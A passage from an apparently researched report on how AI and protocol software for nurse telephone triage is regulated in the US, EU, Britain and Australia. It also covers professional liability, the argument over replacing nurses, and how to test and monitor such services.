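The fourth condition is that the nurse must be able to judge the advice for herself. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the information the software uses and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show the nurse the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing. FDA recommends providing this background even when the software is complex or proprietary, but warns developers not to overload the user with detail.

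A protocol program can meet much of this by displaying the question that triggered the disposition. The nurse sees "constant belly pain for more than two hours" and knows what to challenge. An AI interviewer has to do more. If it counted unmentioned symptoms as absent, as the published version of ALLMTS does, it could not warn her that nobody had asked about pain. A company that limits what its engine reveals to protect its model, as Infermedica does, might also struggle to show enough of the engine's reasoning.

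One of FDA's examples shows how hard the condition can be to meet even without time pressure. A program analyzes a patient's record after a mammogram and lists options for follow-up. Its maker discloses that the program was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. FDA still considers the program a device, because the clinician can't tell which details it took from the record, whether the training cases resemble their own patients or which variables most influenced the result.

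FDA also says that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It bases this on automation bias, which it expects to worsen when people must act fast. The 2022 guidance had placed this limit under the third condition. According to Covington, FDA addressed a complaint about how it had read the statute by moving the limit, but left its overall approach unchanged.

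FDA gives no example of phone triage software. The closest example that uses the word "triage" is a hospital program that feeds a radiologist's findings into a "stroke triage algorithm", which then advises whether the patient should go to a major stroke centre. FDA classes the program as a device because its output is specific and time-critical.

Under FDA's other examples, calls to nurse lines fall on both sides of the boundary. FDA will leave alone a program that chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but not one that does so for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency. It will also leave alone a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, unless the prediction covers the next 24 hours. The nurse cannot know which kind of call she has until she has asked the first questions. When she uses software to ask a man with chest pain about sweating,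 she wants to know whether he is having a heart attack now, rather than his future risk.

A developer could reply that most callers need only an appointment or advice, and that a nurse who talks to someone for five minutes has time to think. Covington notes that FDA has never said when a decision becomes time-critical, so the argument is open. It is strongest for the protocol program, because FDA already exempts similar software that matches a patient's details to a clinical guideline. It is much weaker for software whose purpose includes finding the few emergencies among thousands of calls.

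No regulator has ruled on the three fictional products, so the less certain entries in this table are judgments.

| Condition | Protocol program | AI interviewer | Autonomous tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images or body signals | Met | Met if it uses only the caller's words | Met if it uses only the caller's words |
| Medical information | Met | Met if it relies on accepted sources | Met if it relies on accepted sources |
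| Recommendations to a professional | Leniency needed for a single disposition | Leniency needed for a single disposition | Not met |
| Basis open to independent review | Arguable for routine complaints, doubtful for emergencies | Doubtful, especially for emergencies | Not met |

When a product contains both exempt and regulated functions, FDA assesses the regulated ones. If the AI interviewer interrupted the conversation to tell the man to call an ambulance, it would be advising a patient, whatever it later told the nurse. Many clinicians would consider that interruption its most important safety feature.

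### American rules for software that advises patients

The autonomous tool fails the third condition because it advises patients directly. FDA says that software which gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, instead of professionals, meets the definition of a device. The nurse's absence matters because nobody with clinical training is there to question the advice.

In practice, such software may face fewer obstacles than a tool for nurses. FDA publishes a list of software for which it does not enforce the device rules because, it says, the software poses "lower risk to the public". Two entries together come close to describing an online symptom checker. One covers symptom checklists that provide possible conditions and advice on when to consult a professional, and the other covers questionnaires that recommend the most appropriate type of health care facility.

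An autonomous tool that asks fixed questions and sends the vomiting man to an emergency department could therefore reach the American public without FDA review. Software that gave a nurse the same advice might need clearance, because she would have too little time to check it. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds, since the patient has no more time than the nurse and much less training.

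It is uncertain whether the list protects a tool that uses a language model. Its entries describe checklists and questionnaires, and one is dated 2016. Covington reported in January 2026 that FDA planned to revise the underlying policy during the fiscal year, and said the revision might clarify the line between symptom checkers and regulated decision support for patients.

FDA has since begun to consider risk in a way that would make the list harder to defend. On 18 August 2026 it released a discussion paper on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The proposed framework considers both how independently the software directs or takes action and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA is also considering whether software for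 patients carries more risk because patients are less able to judge its reliability.

Some of FDA's examples resemble the work of a nurse line. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the scale. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department for chest pain ranks high, although the software only provides information in both cases. The paper also reports that sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a harm. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) confirms that FDA is considering over-triage as well as under-triage.

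FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not change the rules. The agency says on the paper's web page that it is not draft guidance and does not address whether FDA has the legal authority to adopt its ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. The new paper also leaves open which functions are devices. It drew more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

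Few precedents exist so far. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, as a language model function under a clinician's supervision, and says it has "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". The two reports may differ only over whether a model that conducts the conversation but does not make the decision counts as generative AI in the regulated part. UpDoc's design is relevant to nurse lines because Infermedica's chat version divides the work in a similar way.

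### European device classes

In the European Union, a nurse does not take software out of the device rules. The Medical Device Regulation covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, whoever makes those decisions. Its Rule 11 sets the class according to the harm a decision could cause:

- Class IIa is the starting point.
- Class IIb applies if the decision could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery.
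- Class III applies if it could lead to death or irreversible deterioration.

An outside body must assess products in all three classes before sale. The protocol program would probably be a device if it calculated a disposition from the nurse's answers, but probably not if it only displayed text for her to read, like an electronic book. The AI interviewer and the autonomous tool would be devices.

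A literal reading of Rule 11 would put much triage software in class III, because a wrong disposition can kill. European guidance is less strict because it also considers how much the software contributes to the decision. It ranks triage between informing a clinician and making the diagnosis, so triage software for critical conditions generally falls in class IIb. Healthdirect Australia says that Infermedica's platform, which includes the engine Healthdirect's nurses use, has a class IIb certificate. DERM, a skin cancer program that Healthdirect Australia plans to offer alongside the platform in ChatGPT, assesses photographs of skin without a clinician and is in class III.

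### The AI Act and emergency triage

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. These cover risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping and incident reporting, among other things (Pinsent Masons, *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, 2026). Triage software can fall into this class in two ways.

Under the Act, an AI system that is itself a medical device and needs an outside assessment is automatically high-risk. A system can also be high-risk if its purpose is on the list of sensitive uses in the Act's third annex. The list includes evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or deciding their priorities, and triaging emergency patients.

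It is unclear whether the annex covers a non-emergency nurse line. Its callers have not dialled an emergency number, so the entry on emergency calls probably does not apply. But many lines decide who should go to an emergency department, and staff on Copenhagen's 1813 helpline can offer a caller an emergency appointment. Software that made such decisions could reasonably count as triage for emergency patients, though the argument would be weak for a line that handles only minor complaints. The question often has little practical effect, because a class IIb triage engine that uses AI is already high-risk as a medical device.

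The reason a system counts as high-risk affects when its duties begin. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment delayed them so that officials could finish the standards and guidance companies need. According to Pinsent Masons, which reported the deal before its formal adoption, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An AI interviewer that is high-risk only because it is a medical device therefore gets the August 2028 date. If the same product also triages emergency patients, it fits both descriptions, and a cautious developer would prepare for December 2027.

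The Act exempts some preparatory tasks from the annex, so the developer of an AI interviewer might argue that its product only prepares information for a nurse. A tool that wrote a plain summary would have a better claim to the exemption than one that recommended a disposition. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and profiling can include automatically evaluating someone's health. Under the 2026 deal, companies that consider their systems exempt must still register them in an EU database.

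The protocol program probably falls outside the AI Act, because the Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The calls about Sam Morrish and William Mead used this kind of software, so the Act would probably not have covered it, even in an EU country.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. The EU thus requires human oversight, which in America can exempt software from regulation. A service must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out.

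The oversight that the article requires depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, and a nurse does not have to decide every case. A service might therefore try to comply by having clinicians monitor an autonomous tool and intervene when something goes wrong. It is not yet clear whether that would be enough for software that sends people with chest pain home.

### Britain and Australia

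Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002, which follow the EU's older and more lenient rules. Software that only asks about symptoms usually falls into class I, the lowest, for which manufacturers declare their own compliance. In 2022 the government said it intended to adopt an international classification for software, which would move some products into higher classes. The regulator set up a commission in 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

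Infermedica's platform is on the British regulator's register, according to Healthdirect Australia. A company registers a product to notify the regulator that it is selling it, and registration does not mean that officials have tested the product. The platform received more scrutiny for its European certificate. English services must also meet separate clinical safety standards, whatever the device class.

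Australia classifies medical software partly by who receives its output. A program that itself diagnoses a disease that could kill without urgent treatment belongs in class III, but it belongs in class IIb if it instead gives the information to a health professional who makes the diagnosis. The rules for software that recommends treatment follow the same pattern, so putting a nurse between the program and the caller can lower the class by one level.

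Australia has an exemption similar to the American one. Decision support does not need an entry in the national register of medical devices if it only advises health professionals, is not meant to replace their judgment, and does not analyse images or signals from another device. Unlike exempt software in America, it remains a medical device, so its maker must meet basic safety requirements and report serious incidents. After a review in 2025, the regulator decided to reconsider some of its exclusions for software.

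In June 2026, Healthdirect Australia said Australian registration of Infermedica's platform was under way. Its nurses had been using the engine across the helpline since 2023. The exemption could cover the nurses' tool, because a professional receives the recommendation and gives the final disposition, but not the planned assistant in ChatGPT, which would advise consumers directly. Healthdirect cautions that the European certificate is based on international use, not on Australian evidence or approval.

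### Sold as support, used as something else

All these regulatory systems rely heavily on the maker's intended purpose. European regulators look for it in the label, instructions and advertising, and the American conditions also depend on what the software is for. The term "decision support" therefore mainly describes how a company sells its product. A nurse line can buy software sold as decision support and use it in a way that leaves the nurse little to decide.

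Suppose the AI interviewer talks to each caller for eight minutes, at 150 words a minute. A nurse who reads 240 words a minute would need five minutes to read the 1,200-word transcript. If the service expects her to deal with 20 callers an hour, she has three minutes for each, including any time she spends talking to them, so she will have to rely on the summary and the recommended disposition. A second service could buy the same product and give its nurses ten minutes per caller. Only the second service's nurses would have time for an independent review, even though the label, the device class and the legal exemption would be the same at both services.

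Triage software also stops being decision support when staff are instructed to follow it, because the software is then making the decision, even if a person reads it aloud. The NHS 111 service that took the call about William Mead had trained its handlers not to depart from the script.

Software that isn't sold as a medical product can still affect triage. Hall Render notes that workflow support and patient outreach may fall outside FDA's authority. The Duke Cancer Institute's voice agent filters calls, a seemingly administrative task, but if it misclassified a feverish patient's call as a scheduling request, it would in effect give her a non-urgent disposition.

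FDA's discussion paper suggests a stricter test of what software does. According to Hall Render, FDA thinks an output can direct a patient's actions even without words such as "recommend" or "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. Innolitics reports that FDA would judge a chatbot on realistic conversations, because a conversation that begins with general information can end with the chatbot telling someone what to do. This test would catch an autonomous tool with a cautious disclaimer. It would do less about the hurried nurse, because her lack of time comes from the service's staffing and would not show up in the software's output.

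The EU's AI Act goes some way toward making the service responsible too. A service that gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose can take on the developer's legal duties. A nurse line that built emergency triage on an ordinary chatbot could not avoid responsibility just by citing the chatbot company's terms of use.

People already use chatbots for purposes their makers may not have intended. Healthdirect Australia says that general-purpose assistants should provide only education and information, not diagnosis or treatment. It cites Australian research, commissioned by OpenAI, in which 55% had used ChatGPT to check symptoms before seeing a doctor. Healthdirect plans to have Infermedica's engine lead the questioning when a user tags Healthdirect in ChatGPT. It acknowledges that it cannot control the whole experience inside another company's assistant. It is starting with an invited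 group of consumers, whose experience will help determine which regulatory approvals it needs before a wider release.

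## Professional responsibility and the argument over replacing the nurse

Device regulators decide whether a company may sell triage software, but separate laws govern who may assess a patient, and legislators wrote those laws for people. A nurse needs a licence to do the work and can lose it for giving a careless disposition. Nursing bodies, unions and American state legislatures are now arguing over whether software, which has no licence, may decide a caller's disposition.

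### Why triage counts as nursing

The nurse who advised the father to keep his feverish daughter at home collected facts, judged how urgent the case was, and decided who should see the girl and how soon, all without diagnosing her. Illinois law treats this kind of work as nursing. The state's Nurse Practice Act, which the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* would amend, excludes medical diagnosis from a registered nurse's practice but includes assessment. One kind of assessment involves deciding who needs to know about a patient's situation and when to tell them, which is close to what a nurse does on a triage call.

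The professional boundary lies between recording an answer and interpreting it. A receptionist can write down a caller's "belly pain since noon" without assessing him, but she is assessing him if she then tells him he can wait until morning. Some countries allow people who aren't clinicians to make that assessment, and call handlers in England do so thousands of times a day.

When a nurse makes the decision, her professional bodies hold her responsible for it, whatever the software recommended. The American Nurses Association's 2022 position statement on AI describes such systems as an adjunct to a nurse's knowledge and skill, and under the association's code of ethics nurses remain accountable for their practice even when technology fails. In Britain, the Nursing and Midwifery Council can strike a nurse off its register for breaching its code, which allows her to delegate a task only to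 someone competent to do it. The code is written with human colleagues in mind, so it gives little help to a nurse trying to establish that a program is competent. The Royal College of Nursing, a professional body and trade union, advises nurses on these duties but does not enforce them.

Rules written specifically for phone work are less developed. Haimi and Wheeler list the American Academy of Ambulatory Care Nursing, which publishes standards for nursing by phone, among the bodies that have addressed phone work, but they find no agreed standards for the experience, qualifications and training of the people who make triage decisions.

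The Illinois bill, which is only a proposal, takes a strict view of professional responsibility. It would bar AI from making a triage determination without a nurse's review and approval. The nurse would have to check each output independently and write down why she accepted or rejected it. A nurse who takes 40 calls a shift and accepts 83% of recommendations, the rate at Healthdirect, would write about 33 notes explaining why she agreed, which would take nearly 17 minutes at half a minute each.

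### Who may be called a nurse

So far, states have mostly legislated about which titles software may use. Oregon passed its law after a technology company announced an AI program that could take over nursing work for $9 an hour, about a tenth of what nurses earned, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2025). Travis Nelson, a state representative and nurse, introduced a bill to stop any "nonhuman entity" from using the title "nurse". The committee discussed the risk of confusing patients, among other issues (Nieubuurt (2025), in *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary*).

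The Senate narrowed the ban in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025) on AI using certain titles. The amended bill lists eight titles, including "registered nurse" and "licensed practical nurse", and their abbreviations. It no longer lists "nurse" alone, so the new ban would not by itself stop a company from calling its product an "AI nurse".

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) sets a broader test, barring developers and services from using any term, in advertising or in the product itself, that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the licensing boards can go to court to stop it. A voice agent that introduced itself as "Sarah from the nursing team" would probably break this law even if it never claimed to be a nurse.

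The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2155* (2026), which reserves the word "nurse" for licensed humans, passed by 87 votes to 8 in the House and 46 to 2 in the Senate. The Washington State Nurses Association says in *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse* (2026) that the law also stops automated triage tools from suggesting that they provide "nursing services". That goes further than the text, which deals with titles and with people who practise without a licence. Delaware has gone further than Washington by barring AI from holding a nursing licence, according to Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026).

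None of these four laws clearly forbids software from doing triage under another name. A product called a "care navigator" could question the man with belly pain and send him to hospital, as online symptom checkers have done for years. Honest labels help callers decide how far to trust the advice, but don't make it correct.

AB 1979, one of two further California bills that address the decision itself, would give a doctor or nurse the final say in a patient's care and stop providers from using AI for work that requires a licence. The Legislature passed it in late August 2026, and it was to take effect in January if Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). An earlier version would also have banned using AI to direct or guide unlicensed workers, according to a fact sheet from the union National Nurses United. Such a ban could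 rule out England's arrangement, in which software guides call handlers, if the software counted as AI.

The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, co-sponsored the law on misleading labels, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025). An analysis for the California Assembly shows that the association opposed AB 1979 in committee, along with hospital and technology groups. Few people will defend a chatbot that poses as a nurse, but people disagree about laws that restrict which decisions clinics may automate.

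### Who answers for a wrong disposition

A patient who sues for negligence must usually show that the nurse owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful nurse, and harmed the patient as a result. The nurse's employer is normally liable for her negligence too. A licensing board can also discipline her, whether or not anyone sues. These principles apply with or without software, but two fictional calls show where they become uncertain.

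In the first case, the nurse follows a wrong recommendation. The caller is the 80-year-old woman with diabetes whose symptoms all fell just short of the protocol's thresholds. The program recommends care at home, the nurse agrees, and the woman dies of a blocked bowel two days later. The nurse's best defence is that she followed a protocol her employer had approved, which is evidence of reasonable care. But she had heard about the woman's age, her diabetes and three symptoms close to the thresholds, and under Schmitt-Thompson's guide for such protocols, nurses should use a more urgent disposition when several moderate signs combine. The ombudsman took the same view of the nurse in Sam Morrish's case.

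The defence gets stronger if the nurse could not have known about the pain. If an AI interviewer had questioned the woman and left the pain out of its summary, and the service had given the nurse three minutes to approve it, a court would have reason to look at both the service and the company that built the interviewer. It is unsettled how the court would divide the blame. New EU rules treat software as a product, so an injured patient can claim from its maker without proving carelessness. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the patient must still prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

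Either kind of claim can fail if the claimant cannot prove that the alleged fault caused the harm. For example, the evidence at Sandra Finch's inquest pointed more to the long delay than to the wrong category as the cause of her death.

In the second call, the program correctly recommends sending the man with constant belly pain to an emergency department. The nurse thinks he has a stomach bug and tells him to see a doctor the next day, and his appendix bursts overnight. Overriding the program was not negligent in itself, because professional rules expect her to use her own judgment. But the record contains a timestamped warning that she chose not to follow, which makes her decision harder to defend. She could defend it if she had noted that a surgeon examined the man that morning and found nothing wrong. Without a note of her reasons, she would have to explain from memory, perhaps years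 later, why she overrode the program.

It is also unclear how the standard of care will change as software improves. If a program became demonstrably better than most nurses at recognising appendicitis, a reasonably careful nurse might need a good reason to go against its advice. Courts could eventually treat ignoring the program like ignoring an abnormal blood test. They have not yet done so with AI triage, and an average accuracy figure would not show whether the nurse or the program was right about a particular caller.

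These risks push nurses towards more urgent care, because accepting a recommendation is easier to defend than lowering it, and patients sent to hospital needlessly rarely sue. A nurse worried about her licence will therefore accept urgent recommendations and raise doubtful ones. This protects some patients but also crowds emergency departments.

California's AB 2575 is meant to remove part of the pressure on nurses. Under an April version described in an analysis for the California Legislature (2026), employers must tell staff that they may override decision support, and may not punish a worker solely for overriding it or relying on it. That would protect nurses from their employers in either case, but not from a patient's lawsuit. According to National Nurses United, the bill that the Legislature passed also stops developers and services from defending themselves by scapegoating the worker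 who used the tool.

The Illinois bill leaves responsibility with the nurse but would require her employer to train her on the system's known failures and let her see the inputs and main factors behind each recommendation. Without that information and the time to use it, a nurse can be blamed for a system she cannot really control.

### The case for requiring a nurse

Much of the argument for keeping the nurse rests on what she can hear. A caller may insist that he is fine while stopping for breath every few words. A summary of his words would leave out the best evidence that he is ill.

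Software may also be able to detect distress in a caller's voice. Ellipsis Health, which makes the voice agent that Duke Cancer Institute is adopting, markets it as "emotionally intelligent", but that sales description is not evidence that it can pick out a sick caller. The Illinois bill would stop AI from inferring a person's emotions for clinical decisions, which would preserve the nurse's advantage by law even if software became better at detecting distress. Distress can also mislead, because frightened callers with minor illnesses can sound worse than stoical callers with serious ones. The nurse's advantage depends on telling these callers apart, and services could measure whether nurses can do so.

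A nurse can also persuade someone who does not want to go. When the man with belly pain says he'll see how he feels tomorrow, she can ask what is stopping him. He may have nobody to look after his children, or dread the bill. She can help with the first problem and explain what could happen if he waits. Haimi and Wheeler observe that a disposition may include a statement such as "your symptoms sound urgent" to motivate the patient. But in the studies where 30% to 40% of callers did not go to the emergency department when told to, people staffed the phone services, so those figures are not evidence that software would persuade fewer callers.

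Accountability is harder to transfer from a nurse to software. A nurse can explain her decision to a grieving family, and a board can stop her from practising. Supporters of autonomous triage could reply that a company can pay damages and withdraw a faulty product, and that withdrawing it protects more patients than disciplining one nurse. Both remedies begin only after somebody notices the harm, and nurse lines often miss it. Knowing she might have to answer for a decision may make a nurse more careful when she makes it, but she can still be careless when she is tired and has a queue of callers.

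Some argue that nurses are needed for rare emergencies because they can reason about situations the protocol does not cover. A program cannot suggest a disease missing from its knowledge base, but a nurse can think "this is odd" and send the caller in. Hannah Royle's case shows the limits of this argument, since the call handler consulted a nurse, and a nurse may not recognise a condition she has never seen. A fairer version of the argument is that a nurse can act on unease without knowing its cause, if the service allows her to.

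Nurses' unions make all of these arguments, and they also have jobs to protect. The California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, sponsored AB 1979, and its members picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI in the week KALW reported on the bill. National Nurses United argues that employers will sacrifice safe staffing by using AI to save on labour. The union would have reason to oppose a $9-an-hour replacement even if it were excellent. Hospitals and technology companies would gain from cheaper triage even if it were somewhat worse. Haimi and Wheeler, who represent neither side, also warn that institutions may reduce safety by using less qualified staff to save money.

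The unions' interest is a reason to check their claims, but it does not refute them. It may have more influence on what they ask for. A law that gives a nurse the final say protects jobs immediately, but it protects patients only if the nurse has time to consider each decision. The case for one of the California bills, summarised in an analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), includes an acknowledgement that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". If the law required only a nurse's approval, a service could comply by having a nurse click "accept" every thirty seconds.

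Part of the professional position does not depend on evidence about error rates. In *Nurse title protection*, WSNA accepts AI as a useful support tool but holds that it must never take the place of a human in providing care. A good enough trial could overturn that rule if the reason for it is that software is less safe, but not if the reason is that a sick person is owed another person's attention. A caller might reasonably want that attention and still prefer a correct answer from a machine to a wrong one from a nurse, so legislators need to know which reason they are acting on.

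### The case for triage without a nurse

If a study of similar callers found that an autonomous tool and nurses provided equally good care, the strongest remaining reason to use the tool would be that it can answer everyone at once. Callers who give up waiting receive no disposition, and error rates based on completed calls exclude them.

In a fictional example, 10,000 people with urgent conditions phone a nurse line. Of these, 6% hang up before reaching a nurse and get no care in time. The nurses under-triage 4% of the rest. That leaves 600 + 376 = 976 people without timely care. With an autonomous tool, 1% of callers hang up and the tool under-triages 7% of the rest, which leaves 100 + 693 = 793. The tool is less accurate than the nurses, but 183 fewer people go without timely care because fewer callers hang up.

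The result depends on the 6% who hang up. Many of them will call an ambulance or go to hospital, and if half of the 600 did so, the nurse line would do better. A service can also shorten its queue by hiring nurses, or by having software handle appointment requests while nurses handle symptoms. But where nurses are scarce, a law requiring a nurse for every decision doesn't increase their number. In Sandra Finch's case, the delay occurred at the step meant to add human judgment.

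Consistency is another advantage. The English records showed how much the risk of under-triage can depend on the clinician, and callers cannot choose who answers. A program with fixed rules gives the same answer at any hour. However, it also repeats the same mistake with every caller who fits the pattern, whereas a careless nurse affects only their own callers. Language models are less consistent than fixed rules because a change in wording can change their advice.

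People also ask software about their health. Healthdirect Australia cites an OpenAI figure of about 40 million health questions a week to ChatGPT. Many come from people who would not have phoned anyone, and who may rely on an untested answer if they have no tested triage tool. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises research by Cotte and colleagues in which patients who used an AI self-assessment tool became less uncertain and used care more appropriately. This supports offering such tools to people who would otherwise decide alone, but improvement after using the tool does not show that it did as well as a nurse would have.

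Defenders of nurse lines can reply that a better chatbot need not replace the phone service. The risk is that if a national health service puts its name on a chatbot, some people who would have phoned a nurse will use it instead. Suppose 1,000 people use the chatbot. Even a mediocre one could do more good than harm if 900 of them would otherwise have had no advice, but it would have to match the nurse if 900 would otherwise have spoken to one. A service can find out which is true by asking users what they would have done and by tracking whether calls fall.

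### A nurse who decides and a nurse who is available

Services often promise that a nurse is involved, but this can mean that the nurse decides every case, decides only the cases that the software passes on, or is available to patients who ask.

| Service | What the software does | When a nurse or other clinician takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Healthdirect's helpline | Recommends a disposition | A nurse decides every case |
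| Duke Cancer Institute | Takes details and filters out non-clinical calls | A nurse decides the symptom calls that reach her |
| NHS App | Assesses symptoms and points to a service | Depends on the final design |
| Healthdirect in ChatGPT | Asks questions and gives a disposition | When the user asks |

At Duke, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26% in the pilot, according to Yesil. The institute expects the agent, called Sage, to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year, roughly equal to three and a half full-time employees. By this account, Duke has automated the sorting of calls and kept symptom decisions with nurses. That division of work could change, because Ellipsis Health has added symptom assessment to Sage through a partnership with the company Clearstep, although that doesn't mean Duke uses the feature. If it did, the agent could influence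 which symptoms a nurse treats as urgent as well as which calls she receives.

Reimagine Care, another American cancer service, keeps nurses involved in the care of its highest-risk patients. It pairs AI-supported triage with oncology-trained nurses, and its work with a large Texas practice now includes patients receiving CAR T-cell therapy (Caffrey, 2026, *Reimagine Care Pitches a “Travel Desk” for Patients Between Cancer Visits*). This treatment uses a patient's own modified immune cells and can cause severe reactions, so a fever that would be trivial in most callers may be an emergency in these patients.

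The NHS App plan is much larger. Stan (2026) reports in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* that the tool will steer patients in England to a family doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department, reaching 200,000 people in its first year and all users by April 2028. The government says that a trial at a Sussex practice cut phone queues for appointments by 29%, but nobody has independently published this figure. Health leaders have criticised the evidence for the wider programme's productivity gains as thin. Their criticism is fair, but even a solid productivity figure would not establish that the tool is safe, because shorter queues do not show whether patients went to the right place.

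In the pilot, the NHS tool summarised symptoms for clinicians. If a clinician reads each summary before the patient gets an answer, the app's role is to collect information. If the app sends a patient to a pharmacy without review, and what looked like indigestion is a heart attack, no clinician had a chance to object. The government could require different levels of review for different answers, for example by letting the app send people to hospital but having a clinician approve anything less urgent.

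Healthdirect's trial divides the work more clearly. Someone who writes that they fell and grazed a cheek would first get questions about concussion and why they fell, then advice on the wound. The user can switch at any point to a nurse, who can continue from the chat. Healthdirect acknowledges that generative AI may state false information confidently or tell people what they want to hear, but its chief executive, Bettina McMahon, argues that "the greater risk lies in standing still".

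Making a nurse available only on request is a weak defence against false reassurance, because the people who most need her have been wrongly reassured and are less likely to ask. Suppose 10,000 users have urgent conditions and the software under-triages 500 of them. A nurse who decided every case and caught 60% of those errors would correct 300. If she saw only users who asked for her, and one in ten of the 500 did, she would see 50 and correct 30. Raising her catch rate to 90% would correct 15 more.

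Healthdirect could narrow this gap by having the software automatically pass a conversation to a nurse when the patient is a small child, the user cannot answer an important question, or the user seems unconvinced by the advice. NHS 111 online already has a similar rule for children under five. Silverboard and colleagues report that Utah is testing AI autonomy on a narrower task, in a supervised pilot that lets AI renew certain routine prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Unlike someone who phones with a new pain, those patients already have a diagnosis and a treatment that a clinician chose.

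## Testing and monitoring a triage service

Before a service lets software answer some callers without a nurse, it needs to know how often the software misjudges the service's own callers, how often its nurses notice these errors, and whether either figure has changed since the last software update. No single test can establish all three. A sensible programme starts with cheap tests that put nobody at risk and moves to real callers only when the results justify it.

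| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log and safety case | Which failures the service has foreseen, and its defences | How often any of them happens |
| Vignettes | Whether the software chooses well when it has the facts | Whether it would have obtained the facts |
| Simulated callers | Whether anyone asks for the decisive fact | How common such callers are |
| Silent running | How often the software is wrong on real calls | How nurses and callers react to its advice |
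| Supervised use | How often nurse and software together are wrong | How the software would do alone |
| Release of low-risk calls | What happens to callers with no nurse | Harm to callers whom nobody follows up |

Most published research covers only the early stages of testing. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, cite a review of 22 studies of AI triage, 19 of them in emergency departments or hospitals. The three from primary care used vignettes or interviews, and none followed real patients in general practice.

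### The hazard log and the safety case

A hazard log is a running list of the ways a system could hurt someone. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, which sets requirements for suppliers, calls for a log that tracks each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version numbers or timestamps. A safety case is a written argument, based on the log and the test results, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

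One hazard might be recorded as "software counts an unmentioned symptom as absent". As a result, a man in constant pain could be told to care for himself at home. An "unknown" answer that prompts the nurse to ask about the symptom could guard against this, and the safeguard could be tested with simulated calls in which the patient mentions his pain only when asked. If the safety case relies on nurses to catch any remaining errors, it should include a measurement of how often they do.

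England divides this work between two standards. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to appoint a clinical safety officer, and to manage clinical risks and keep safety documents throughout development. DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the product. The deaths described earlier show why both are necessary. The missing question about blue lips in Theo Tuikubulau's case belonged in a manufacturer's log. Sandra Finch died while waiting in a review queue that had no time limit. No manufacturer could have fixed that, so it belonged in the log of the service using the software.

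The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. By law, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which means taking them into account, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. This duty is looser than NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* suggests when it tells developers that this clinical risk management work is "legally required". Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance and to bind IT suppliers too.

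NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025 with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted the two standards to stay mandatory, but they found important gaps on AI, thought the checks on compliance were insufficient and wanted stronger monitoring after launch. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. For now, a service that follows both standards still has to work out for itself how to test a language model.

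Even after revision, a hazard log contains only the hazards that somebody has thought of, and its estimated frequencies are guesses until someone tests the software.

### Healthdirect's test of new software against old

When Healthdirect replaced its triage software, Luckraj and colleagues ran the same 47 vignettes through both programs. The new program chose the right disposition in 31 cases and the old one in 27. Over-triage fell from 13 cases to 7, but under-triage rose from 7 to 9. The researchers still concluded that the new program was "at least as safe" as the old.

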